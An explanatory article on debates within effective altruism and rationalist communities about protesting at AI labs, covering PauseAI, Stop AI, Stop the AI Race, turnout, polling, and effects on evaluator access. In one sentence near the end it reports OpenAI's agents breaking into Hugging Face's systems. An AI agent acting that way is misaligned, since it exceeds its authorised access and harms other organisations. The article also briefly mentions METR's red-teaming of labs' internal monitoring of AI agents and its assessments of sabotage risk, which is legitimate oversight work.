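# Arguments within effective altruism and rationalist circles against protesting at AI labs

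## The protests, the communities and the question in dispute

Since 2023, people who fear that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity have demonstrated outside AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of the most detailed objections to these protests came from people with the same fear in effective altruism and the rationalist community, two overlapping circles that had worried about AI for years before most of the public had heard of the problem. They argued that protesting at labs could make the world less safe, because companies might stop listening to safety researchers. They also argued that a clumsy early campaign might make the public less receptive to a better one later, or make the whole cause look eccentric, and that orderly marches might lead to blockades or worse.

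### Two communities and their forums

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It began with a strong interest in global poverty, and AI risk later became one of its main causes. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for discussion of how to reason well. Yudkowsky was already worried about AI, so the subject was part of LessWrong from the beginning. EA has its own forum, the Effective Altruism Forum, and many people write on both.

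Many of them also live near the labs. The EA Forum post *Why aren't we protesting AI acceleration in the street?* listed San Francisco's large EA and rationalist community among the reasons a protest outside a company's headquarters would be practical. But the idea was also awkward, because the people inside the building were often friends or former colleagues.

Readers on both forums vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Votes from users with more karma count for more, and posts with high scores stay visible for longer. LessWrong has a separate agreement vote for comments, but in 2023 it had none for posts, so a low score on a proposal could mean that voters disliked the plan, the write-up or both. Karma therefore reflects the opinions of regular users and is a poor guide to opinion among everyone who worries about AI.

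LessWrong's moderators also review a new user's first post before it appears, and they can hide a later post by turning it back into a draft. In spring 2023, one moderator did this to a later post by a newcomer who wanted to picket OpenAI and whose first post had fallen to a score of −30.

### Why the insiders came first

Before 2023, hardly anyone in either community campaigned in the street. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the older approach as an "inside game" in which advocates took safety research jobs at labs, or posts in government and think tanks, and pressed for caution from there.

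Holly Elmore, who later set up PauseAI US, explained the reasoning behind this insider strategy in an interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. People in AI safety assumed that the public could not follow the issue, and that anyone who raised it with a politician would seem crazy and lose all influence. So they tried to solve the technical problem themselves and win over the people building the systems. Elmore had rejected this strategy by the time of the interview, but she granted that it had once made sense. Morgan (2026), in an essay on the activist group Stop AI, likewise reports that concern about being taken seriously had kept the movement cautious.

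The insiders' strategy had produced gains that its defenders stood to lose. Transformer lists President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, parts of the EU's AI Act, and computing power that safety researchers won for their work inside the labs. It adds that some of these gains proved fragile, as the Trump administration rescinded the executive order and, by late 2025, the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Critics of the strategy could therefore question how much of the progress would last.

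Then the assumption about the public no longer held. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 it released GPT-4, a much stronger model. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Morgan counts more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts as signatories, including Elon Musk, and by February 2024 PauseAI (2024) put the total above 33,000. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google to warn about the technology. Weeks later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

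No lab paused in response to the letter, but Elmore gave more weight to the opinion polls that followed, which showed wide support for regulation. She reasoned that people who had avoided the public because it would not understand could now stop avoiding it. She expected her colleagues to agree, but many did not. The argument over protest starts with that disagreement, because the polls addressed only one of the reasons for working from the inside. A researcher at OpenAI could accept that voters now understood the danger and still think that a protest outside would make her work there more difficult.

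### The groups that protest

PauseAI, an international group with national branches, wants to halt the training of more capable AI models. It lists its first protests in May 2023, at Google DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco and Microsoft in Brussels. Its protesters accept a code of conduct that commits them to non-violence and to taking responsibility for complying with "all applicable local, regional, and national laws". This rules out civil disobedience, meaning non-violent protest that deliberately breaks the law, such as blocking an office door.

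PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist and has a long history in EA, built it after she had begun organising protests. The pause she calls for is indefinite and global, ideally under a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and would end once someone has shown that going further is safe. Her group does not advocate disruption either.

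Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces Stop AI to an informal "No AGI" hashtag and dates its founding to 2024. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a human at most mental tasks.) Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had met through PauseAI, and Morgan reports that they bonded over the direct action that PauseAI forbids. In its written proposal, Stop AI calls itself a non-violent civil resistance organisation and demands a permanent ban on AGI.

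The group's explanation of how blockades would achieve this depended on who gave it. The plan for its first barricade, which an organiser posted on the EA Forum as *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. The organiser's own view was more modest: a few people at the gate could be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and attract attention, but many other communities would have to do the rest.

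Stop the AI Race, the newest group, is led by Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher who had interviewed Elmore for The Inside View. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), it demands that the head of every major lab publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same. The condition addresses a common excuse, that a company which stops alone gives the lead to a rival. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) announced the group's march of March 2026 after Anthropic had revised its safety policy to drop a commitment to pause. His coalition included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, so by then some of the best-known people in rationalist AI safety were willing to march on a lab.

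The group's events in 2026 were marches and rallies, though people who favour civil disobedience also attend them. Futurism reported that Reichstadter, for example, took part in the March event. Of the four organisations, only Stop AI has made breaking the law its method.

### A short chronology

- **Spring 2023:** a software engineer from Portland proposes on LessWrong a week-long picket of OpenAI's headquarters.
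- **29 September 2023:** Elmore leads a protest at Meta's San Francisco building against the open release of its language models.
- **21 October 2023:** PauseAI holds an international protest ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit.
- **12 February 2024:** PauseAI and Kirchner's earlier group, No AGI, protest at OpenAI in San Francisco.
- **From October 2024:** Stop AI sets out to barricade OpenAI's entrance, and its members go on to block the door on several occasions.
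- **September 2025:** Reichstadter goes on hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco, and Trazzi outside Google DeepMind in London.
- **February 2026:** marchers in London walk from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, a route that Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes.
- **21 March 2026:** Stop the AI Race marches on Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.
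- **11 July 2026:** the group marches again, to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- **17 September 2026:** a third San Francisco march goes from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall.
- **October 2026:** activists rally outside OpenAI as part of a nationwide protest, which KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered.
- **14 November 2026:** Stop the AI Race rallies outside OpenAI for a treaty between the United States and China.
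- **19 November 2026:** police arrest four people at a blockade of Anthropic's headquarters, on the day the company's shares begin trading.

The November blockade came late in a day that began with a much larger rally. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was in the crowd, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Most of the demonstrators had left by the time Pho saw people in handcuffs for blocking the front doors (*S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). Anyone judging "the protest" of 19 November has to say whether they mean the rally or the blockade.

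### Three questions in one argument

Much of the forum debate conflated three questions that have separate answers: whether a pause would be good policy, whether people who want one should campaign for it in public, and whether they should protest at AI labs.

The objections can be sorted by which activities they apply to. An objection that pausing would do harm applies to privately lobbying a senator for a pause as much as to marching for one, so it isn't about protest in particular. An objection to public campaigning applies to a rally in a park but not to private lobbying, and an objection to confronting the companies applies to neither.

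The communities were split on policy from the start. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reported that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Some favoured waiting until a pause would improve safety the most. Elmore replied that nobody knows when that will be, and that governments move so slowly that campaigners have to start asking early.

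Disputes of this sort kept coming up in threads that were supposed to be about tactics. Commenters on *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, an EA Forum post about civil disobedience for a pause, discussed the worry that a fairly responsible government might pause alone and leave AI development to less responsible ones. This is a serious worry about national pauses, but it applies just as much to a pause that a minister grants after a private briefing, so it isn't a reason to prefer private briefings to protests.

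The clearest example of someone answering the questions differently comes from *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, an October 2023 conversation in which jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. One speaker had come to think that pausing is better than not pausing, but was not convinced that advocating a pause makes the world better. The other had just talked to a co-organiser of the 21 October protest who was unsure that a pause was good but more confident that advocating one was.

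Each position is coherent. The doubter's reason was that politics gives so little feedback that it is hard to know even whether an action helps or harms, and that actions often have the opposite of their intended effect. This can be true even of campaigning for an excellent policy. The co-organiser's view was reported second-hand, without his reasons, but an argument the pro-advocacy speaker had made earlier would support it. On this account, people who see a "Pause AI" sign learn that AI is dangerous and that not building it is feasible, rather than learning a detailed policy. That lesson could be worth spreading even if a pause turned out to be the wrong remedy. The doubter was uneasy about this gap between slogan and belief, and felt it was almost dishonest to shout for a policy while thinking there was at least a 20% chance it would make things worse.

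The location and demands of a protest can vary just as freely. The San Francisco leg of the October 2023 protest took place in a park and addressed a government summit, so it was public campaigning rather than a protest at a lab. The Meta protest three weeks earlier was at a company's building, but it objected to open release, which a person could oppose without wanting a pause. By autumn 2026 Stop the AI Race was protesting outside labs with demands that only governments could meet. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that the September marchers wanted a global treaty, and Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026) reports that the 14 November rally was aimed at a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

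Elmore had a practical reason for choosing companies. Journalists took far more interest in the Meta protest than in the one in the park. She suspected that a crowd in front of a building gave them a conflict they could follow, although the Meta protest was also the first and so more novel. Some critics objected to her targeting companies, telling her privately that confronting labs would hurt another organisation that needed good relations with them. She said that when she spoke to these organisations, they did not necessarily disagree with her about a pause. Some asked why she would not wait until an AI accident had frightened the public and made campaigning easy.

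## The case for protest as a neglected source of public pressure

In September 2023, the month of the Meta protest, Elmore published an EA Forum essay answering the people who wanted her to wait. She defends public advocacy in general, including protest, and recommends a pause as the message. She argues that hardly anyone in AI safety does public advocacy, that the public is ready to listen, that outside pressure makes inside work more effective, and that "pause" is hard to misread.

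### Elmore's argument

Elmore thought AI safety had too few advocates because the field had filled with people suited to inside work when the public seemed unreachable, and their habits persisted. She had come from animal welfare, where some groups negotiate with food companies, others picket them, and a few break into farms to film the animals. In AI safety, nearly everyone favored negotiation. She thought neglected public advocacy offered a large opportunity, even if it worked only some of the time.

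Elmore also drew on animal welfare to explain how outsiders help insiders. The Humane League, a charity that persuades food companies to sign welfare pledges, also holds protests, and a company has more reason to sign when refusing will lose it customers or bring worse publicity. She applied this to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that in 2023 tested new AI models for dangerous abilities and needed the labs' permission to do so. She argued that if enough voters distrusted the labs, the labs would want the tests to reassure the voters, and the testers could stop worrying about losing access. This works only if labs respond to public distrust by inviting testers in, but the insiders feared that labs would shut testers out along with the protesters.

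Elmore chose "pause" because a campaigner has little control over what politicians do with a message. "Align AI" needs a long explanation, and "regulate AI" could mean dozens of conflicting rules. A politician who half understands "pause" will still tend to slow things down. She also expected the demand to do some good even if it failed, because it makes licensing or compulsory testing look moderate by comparison and puts the burden on companies to prove that their products are safe.

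The slogan has made it clear that protesters want to restrain AI, but less clear how far. Gregory John Ward, PauseAI's Bay Area coordinator, told Middlebrook for *Protest calls for AI treaty* (2026) that his organisation wants to halt new development and leave existing models alone, but that he personally would withdraw some of them. The groups' similar names also cause confusion. A commenter on one of Elmore's later posts blamed PauseAI for disrupting a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then learned that the people responsible were from Stop AI.

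### How receptive the public was

In the week after the Future of Life Institute's letter, YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of US adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, an EA research group where Elmore had worked, repeated the poll and got 51%. In late August 2023, 58% supported a six-month pause. Elmore also cited a survey by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, in which 82% wanted to develop AI slowly and deliberately and 76% worried about extinction. The lower figure from Rethink Priorities is a reason not to rely on exact numbers, but all of these polls found a majority on her side.

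American opinion on AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The Pew Research Center found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025, with 10% more excited than concerned both times. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of the American adults it surveyed wanted superhuman AI never to be built, or not to be built until it was shown to be safe. The institute had organised the pause letter, so it had an interest in that result. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that 2026 research by Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest movements, found autonomous weapons the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat.

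So Elmore was right that the public would listen. But the polls don't measure how much people care, and a person can agree with a pollster about extinction and never think of it again. One PauseAI volunteer wrote in 2026 that most people still hadn't thought or talked much about superintelligence. Another activist, advising a sceptic to hand out flyers, predicted that almost everyone would dislike AI, that between a quarter and a half would be open to the idea that AI could cause extinction, and that the rest would pay more attention to unemployment, deepfakes or military uses. These are activists' impressions, but they fit a public that is worried about AI in general and has no settled view of the catastrophe that worries effective altruists.

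### What onlookers infer from calm experts

Protest may also affect how seriously people take a warning they have already heard. A LessWrong commenter made this argument in reply to someone who thought protest was pointless because everybody now knew about the risk. Most people can't check a technical argument that AI may kill them, so they watch how the people making it behave. Someone who believed a factory was about to poison the town would be furious, and would probably protest at its gates. If AI researchers publish calm papers about extinction and nobody protests, an onlooker will see the danger as remote and academic. On this view, the public had heard the warning and naturally concluded that the experts didn't quite mean it.

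Elmore made a related point about jobs at the labs, arguing that most people find it strange to help build a technology in order to protect the world from it. They may decide that the labs' safety staff are insincere or want regulation that will protect their employer.

How much an onlooker should infer from silence depends on how often sincere people protest, and many never do. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) was written by someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if the labs reach it, and who wouldn't be shocked if they did so within five years. Yet the London march of 28 February 2026 was that person's first protest of any kind, so an onlooker who had taken their earlier absence as a sign of doubt would have been mistaken.

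But the signalling argument is about what onlookers actually infer, fairly or not. Neither Elmore nor the commenter tested it. A simple test would give two groups of people the same expert's warning, tell only one group that the expert has joined a protest, and ask both how sincere the expert seems. Spending an afternoon at a protest may not impress onlookers much. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic and the hunger strikers of 2025 risked their health, which should be stronger evidence of sincerity. The advantage of a march is that hundreds of people can join without making such large sacrifices.

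### How neglected, and why

Effective altruists often split the value of an extra dollar into three factors, which they call importance, tractability and neglectedness:

*good per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)*

In her fundraising appeal for 2026, Elmore projected an annual budget of $440,000 for PauseAI US, with a staff of three, and hoped to raise $1 million. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), EA's largest funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals in February 2025. A donor with $100,000 could increase PauseAI US's budget by about 23%, or that research funding by 0.25%. The third factor therefore favours PauseAI US by about ninety to one. The comparison is rough because other groups also campaign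 in public, and the research figure leaves out every other funder and the labs' own safety teams.

Both kinds of work address the same problem, so the first factor is equal and the comparison depends on the second. An extra dollar does more good in research if a 1% increase in research's resources achieves more than ninety times as much as a 1% increase in PauseAI's, or if protest achieves nothing or does harm. If protest does harm, its neglectedness means that each extra dollar does more damage.

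A cause may also be neglected because sensible people considered it and decided against it. Elmore had other explanations. She thought that EAs had trained for technical work, that this work carried the most status, and that they dismissed a pause because they feared losing their reputation with the industry and their access to it. She also accused Open Philanthropy of turning down pause advocacy in 2023 because it served Anthropic's interests, though her post offered no evidence for this. And she complained that EAs stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea.

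One commenter on the appeal thought it more likely that people simply disagreed about how the public would react to a pause movement, how much safety work was possible inside labs, and how probable catastrophe was. Another asked Elmore for a record of her wins and their costs, and wondered how she could be so confident without one. She had already conceded in February 2025 that no good dataset existed, because every historical movement involves countless uncontrolled variables, but she was still confident in her model of social change. The lack of data weakens her case, but it also weakens any inference from funders' neglect of protest, because if the funders who passed on it had no good evidence either, their decision mostly reflects what they already believed.

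### The value of a researcher's time

A LessWrong user who had downvoted a call to protest argued that time spent protesting has negative value for most people with any background in AI safety, who would do better to read or write papers, run experiments or talk to colleagues. The user added that protesting signals that a person has nothing to offer except their presence.

Attending a protest takes little time. Trazzi scheduled the March 2026 march for a Saturday, from noon to four. Four hours are 0.2% of a 2,000-hour working year, and few researchers would have spent them on a paper. The argument applies better to organisers, who can give up years, but the loss still depends on what else they would have done. Elmore hadn't worked on AI safety before she began campaigning for a pause, and one full-time PauseAI volunteer had quit a job in AI research and development, so neither left a safety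 laboratory to campaign.

Another EA Forum commenter recalled that in 2019 the movement had more enthusiastic people than it could put to work. Members used to discuss a hypothetical "Task Y", something useful that ordinary supporters could do without an elite job, and the commenter thought PauseAI should have been the answer. This seems right for most people who might march. A protest takes much away from other valuable work only if it draws on the few specialists whom labs and ministries want to hire.

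The 2026 EA Forum post *You should come to the AI protest* makes a narrow exception for such people. It applies only if they have strong evidence that their impact depends on a particular job and strong reason to think the employer would reject them for marching. Otherwise, the post argues, enough people are already trying to exert influence from the inside.

Some critics worried more that protesters would take up other people's time. One compared AI policy to a football match in which professionals who have practised together are scoring goals until a beginner wanders onto the pitch. The professionals then have to guard against the beginner's mistakes instead of attacking. A supporter of PauseAI replied that nobody on the professional side was even trying to score. Someone answered that this was completely false, but that they were sorry they couldn't say more. If the insiders' best work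 is confidential, outsiders cannot check what a protest might interrupt, which makes it hard for the two sides to agree on opportunity cost.

### Whether the companies depend on the protesters

When the Portland engineer proposed his picket in 2023, one LessWrong commenter doubted that OpenAI had any reason to care. The commenter argued that a demonstration works best when the target depends on the protesters, because people who can organise a rally can also organise something more disruptive. Bus drivers who march on their depot, for example, show the company that they could also strike. OpenAI doesn't need the people outside its office to like it, so on this view a picket would mainly annoy the staff.

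Elmore's strategy avoids this objection by targeting the government. Politicians need votes even if OpenAI doesn't need public approval, and they can pass laws to stop a company that ignores protesters. According to Africanews, Trazzi said during the September 2026 march that AI executives had asked the US government for regulation and been rebuffed. If that was true, the government was the obstacle, which gave Trazzi a further reason to pressure politicians, over whom voters have more leverage than they have over the labs. The marchers finished at City Hall, where they urged the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency.

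The evidence that this route works is thin. Mark Schlosberg of Food and Water Watch, an environmental group, told the November rally that candidates for governor had won by promising to halt data centre construction. He was speaking as an advocate, and a moratorium on data centres in one state is a much smaller step than a treaty on superintelligence. His account does at least suggest that opposition to AI can become an election issue.

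Labs also depend on employees, customers and investors, and protesters have begun to appeal to all three. In September they called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to resign. The coalition for the March protest included QuitGPT, whose name is an appeal to customers. On the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut, one demonstrator urged colleagues not to invest in its shares. These appeals give protesters leverage only if people act on them, and there is little sign of that so far. Financial Express (2026) reported in July that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had directly responded to Stop the AI Race's demands. The group's website cites a more favorable response from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who replied "I think so" when a journalist raised the idea of a collective pause. But he gave that interview in January, two months before the group's first march.

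### Whether small protests grow

In February 2025 Elmore argued with several LessWrong users over whether her protests were leading anywhere. She said small protests are the only way to get to big ones. When someone asked for figures, she said attendance in San Francisco had stayed at 25 to 40 and that PauseAI by then had more locations and much more organisation.

One sceptic had taken part in protests against SOPA, a US bill on online piracy, and against the rebuilding of a railway station in Stuttgart. As the sceptic remembered, both followed heavy media coverage, were already quite big early on, and grew for about a month before shrinking. Neither had begun with months of small gatherings. The sceptic concluded that a movement that had not grown substantially for many months was unlikely to start growing, and that starting early had little value. The sceptic also suspected that small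 protests might turn the public against the message, but thought this effect minor.

Others replied that Stuttgart had a long history of environmental protest to draw on. One of them suggested that a standing organisation can't produce a mass movement but can be ready for an event that does. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany had large demonstrations because it had a strong environmental movement, while countries without one did almost nothing in response to the same news. Another critic agreed that small protests could help people coordinate, but only once the public already cared, and said that until then they reach only passers-by.

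Thirteen months later, on 21 March 2026, Stop the AI Race drew a much larger crowd. Trazzi had expected about 140 people and afterwards claimed nearly 200. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an essay by one of the speakers, implies about 150. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported only dozens. The higher figures come from people who wanted the march to succeed, but even 150 would be about four times Elmore's best turnout.

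The July march is better documented. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, photographed it and put turnout in the hundreds. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* takes its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. Financial Express gives about 400 without saying who counted, so "over 200" is the safer number.

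Then the crowds became smaller. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen people at the morning gathering on 17 September, and Africanews reported dozens on the march. KQED also put the October rally at about two dozen. On 14 November, Middlebrook counted more than 100 people, while the AFP report in La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, says about 150. For 19 November, the Arabic-language news site Elbadil put the San Francisco crowd at about three times the thirty or so in New York, or roughly ninety people, in two separate groups.

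Much of the apparent collapse in September is probably due to the day of the week. The marches of March, July and November were on Saturdays, and the three smaller events were on working days. Among the Saturday marches, turnout in San Francisco jumped in March, may have risen a little by July, and was near or below its March level in November. The movement did spread. La Nación reports gatherings in some twenty cities on 14 November, including one in Paris that its organiser put at about a hundred people. Yeni Şafak reports more than 300 marchers in London in February and hundreds again in November.

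The sceptic's forecast was wrong about the movement as a whole, which did start growing after a flat period. It was more accurate about PauseAI, because the larger crowd came out for a new group. *Reflections*, written by one of the speakers, says that most of these people had not come to earlier protests, such as PauseAI's, though its writer wasn't sure what had made the difference. So Elmore's small protests did not simply grow into a big one. They may still have helped, since PauseAI joined the March coalition and Trazzi had known her work since 2023.

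Several other things changed at the same time:

- **The speakers.** One reader of *Reflections* had come partly because its writer was on the list.
- **The demand.** Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, joined in July because the demand for a conditional pause was so specific, and would have stayed away from a march on the vague theme that AI is bad.
- **The publicity.** The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander advertised the March protest to the readers of Astral Codex Ten in *Open Thread 424*.
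- **The news.** Anthropic had just dropped its commitment to pause, and a dispute over military AI had already brought protesters to OpenAI earlier in March, as Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes. Both crowds chanted against an "AI surveillance state".
- **The coalition.** Before the July march, Trazzi, in *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, quoted Alexander's estimate that half the participants came from "our conspiracy" and half from groups of the sort that oppose data centres.

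If Alexander's estimate is right and just over 200 people marched in July, about a hundred of them came through AI safety circles. That is still two and a half to four times Elmore's usual crowd, so allies from other causes account for only part of the rise. Those allies also bring their own priorities. An EA Forum critic of PauseAI had warned that a coalition of everyone who dislikes AI would drift towards policies with little bearing on extinction. A new group founded by climate, civil-rights and union leaders organised the October rally, where one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The LessWrong user who marched in London thinks the worry about AI's water use is dumb.

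Alarming news explains less of the turnout than one might expect. The year's most dramatic incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, became public on 16 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). That was five days after the July march, so it can't have increased attendance there, and the next Saturday march in San Francisco was smaller. A PauseAI volunteer thought that other news, the war with Iran and the US government's fight with Anthropic, had reduced coverage of the London march. The speakers, the demand, the publicity and the allies all changed together in March, so the attendance figures can't show which of them mattered most.

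### Who joined from EA and rationalist circles

In the appeal for 2026, Elmore called EAs the hardest people to convince and predicted that many would change their minds once a pause became popular, regardless of her arguments. Within months, some prominent people from these circles were marching, though with another group.

The most established organisation among them was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Trazzi listed its president, Soares, as a speaker for both March and July, along with David Krueger of the non-profit Evitable and Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley. Soares also joined a sister march in Washington in November. Alexander walked the March route and described a friendly police escort in *Open Thread 428*.

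Younger researchers also took part, including Aleesa Carbo, who marched in July. She was a fellow of MATS, a training programme whose graduates often go on to work at labs such as Anthropic, a career path that the insider strategy created. She told the Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not change much but could prompt people to contact their representatives. Her view is close to Elmore's original argument.

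MIRI is also trying to organize a large protest without holding small ones. It asks visitors to its website to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same, so nobody who signs has to join a small protest. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page connected with Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, promises at least a month's notice once the pledges are in, barring an emergency. The pledge solves the coordination problem, but MIRI still has to find 100,000 people who have heard of the danger and care enough to travel.

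## Whether protest costs the cooperation of AI companies

When the Portland engineer proposed picketing OpenAI in spring 2023, one LessWrong user replied that it would probably do more harm than good. The user wrote that protests create "an us vs. them mentality". If pushed to be for or against AI development, the user argued, OpenAI would be for it, and might then harden its position and become less open to cooperating on safety. The user preferred to keep working behind the scenes and gave ARC Evals as an example.

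The objector could point to labs that were already letting outsiders test their models. ARC Evals, then the testing team of the Alignment Research Center, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, according to an entry from 17 March 2023 on METR's *Research* page. The team became METR, a separate non-profit, in December 2023.

Apart from any loss of access, a protest could turn lab staff against safety advocates in general or end the protesters' chances of getting a job at a lab. Each of these harms needs its own evidence, because a company can reject an applicant who once picketed it and still let METR test its next model.

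### What the argument assumes about companies

The "us vs. them" claim depends on lab staff seeing the evaluators as being on the protesters' side. If OpenAI's staff can tell a protester from a researcher at ARC Evals, they have no reason to blame the researcher for the protest. In 2023 they might well have confused the two groups, since both came from the same small community.

The claim that OpenAI would harden its position assumes that its staff respond more to hostility than to argument or cost. Another commenter expected a picket mostly to amplify a "thoughtless mammal-conflict response" in the OpenAI team. But OpenAI already favoured developing AI, as the objector recognised, so a protest could hardly push it into that position. It could only make the company more stubborn about details such as how fast to go and whom to let in.

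The last step in the argument, from stubbornness to lost access, assumes that a lab admits evaluators as a favour. A lab might admit them because they find faults that its own staff missed or, as Elmore argued, because a distrustful public wants reassurance. The lab would then lose something by shutting them out, and an irritating protest would be a poor reason to do so.

A supporter of the picket asked the objector whether climate activists should also stop pressuring fossil fuel companies. The comparison doesn't address the existing safety work that the objector wanted to protect, which depended on a company's consent. But the labs also differ from oil companies in that many of their employees share the protesters' fear of AI, which should make them slower to see a protester as an enemy.

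*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, makes a broader version of the hostility argument. Its author argues that people who expect a rival to destroy them are less likely to look for an arrangement that benefits both. Telling two groups that they are enemies therefore makes conflict more likely, and when powerful AI is involved, it also makes catastrophe more likely. The author thinks activists are especially prone to this because stories about enemies attract attention. The post's only public example is a tweet by Yudkowsky warning Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would discard him like used toilet paper if they could.

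The author distinguishes enmity from conflict, which can be constructive if both parties are looking for a solution. A protest can involve either. A lab could agree to a demand to pause if its rivals do, but its researchers can do little in response to a placard that calls them murderers.

Some commenters thought enmity could be worth its drawbacks. One pointed out that it is often one-sided, and that a group that refuses to recognise an enemy may end up worse off. Another thought that fighting back could give the other side a reason to negotiate. But one complained that LessWrong users had started calling people evil for disagreeing about the level of risk, and that this had repelled AI researchers who might otherwise have listened. That complaint is easier to believe than the 2023 argument because it concerns insults rather than protest itself.

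### Access for outside evaluators

If protests caused evaluators to lose access to the labs, METR, as an evaluator, should have noticed. Protests at the labs began in May 2023, yet METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, shows more work with the labs in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023 and 2024.

The hunger strike that Reichstadter began at Anthropic in September 2025 lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. On 28 October 2025, METR published its review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In March 2026, METR published the results of a more intrusive exercise, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. Stop the AI Race had marched on Anthropic five days before METR published those results. The exercise must have begun before the march, but Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards. METR evaluated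 Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026 and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report that autumn.

OpenAI had faced blockades as well as marches, but it still let METR evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June 2026. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

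The broadest exercise produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR reports having more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind. Protesters had already targeted all four companies.

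There seems to be no public case of a lab ending or refusing such work because of a protest. But a lab that did so would have little reason to announce it, and under METR's terms, any company could leave the 2026 pilot without public notice before it approved the use of its confidential information. METR also acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with the labs. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

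The 2023 objector was right that evaluators need the labs' goodwill. METR had no control over the protesters and could protect that goodwill only through its own conduct, but the labs kept working with it. METR is unusually well connected, though, and the labs might have been less willing to work with a smaller group, or one whose staff joined the marches.

Evaluators faced other obstacles to getting more access. A LessWrong commenter who appeared to be writing for METR said that labs' willingness to share access and information limited evaluations more than METR's own capacity or expertise did. A commenter from SecureBio, which wanted to test models for biological risks before release, noted that without a government mandate, each lab could decide whether to allow such testing. Neither comment mentioned protests. If labs were reluctant anyway, a refusal in the same month as a protest would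 be weak evidence that the protest had caused it.

### Goodwill among staff

Staff could resent protesters even if their company cut nobody off. There is little public evidence of how they feel, and what exists points to pressure from within the companies. A former OpenAI employee, replying to Elmore on the EA Forum, recalled struggling to find the courage to speak out while working there. The commenter said that the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that doing so might well kill everyone, and that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who think they are immune. Those incentives were enough to make staff defensive without a protest, although an angry crowd could give them another reason to stick together.

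The July 2026 march gave employees mixed signals. The EA Forum post inviting people to it told lab staff that they wouldn't be opposing their employer, because the companies had already hinted at stopping the race. It added that people who build these systems are especially credible when they ask for a slowdown. But its author also expected some of the crowd to swear at OpenAI and tell employees to quit, so staff could reasonably remember either message.

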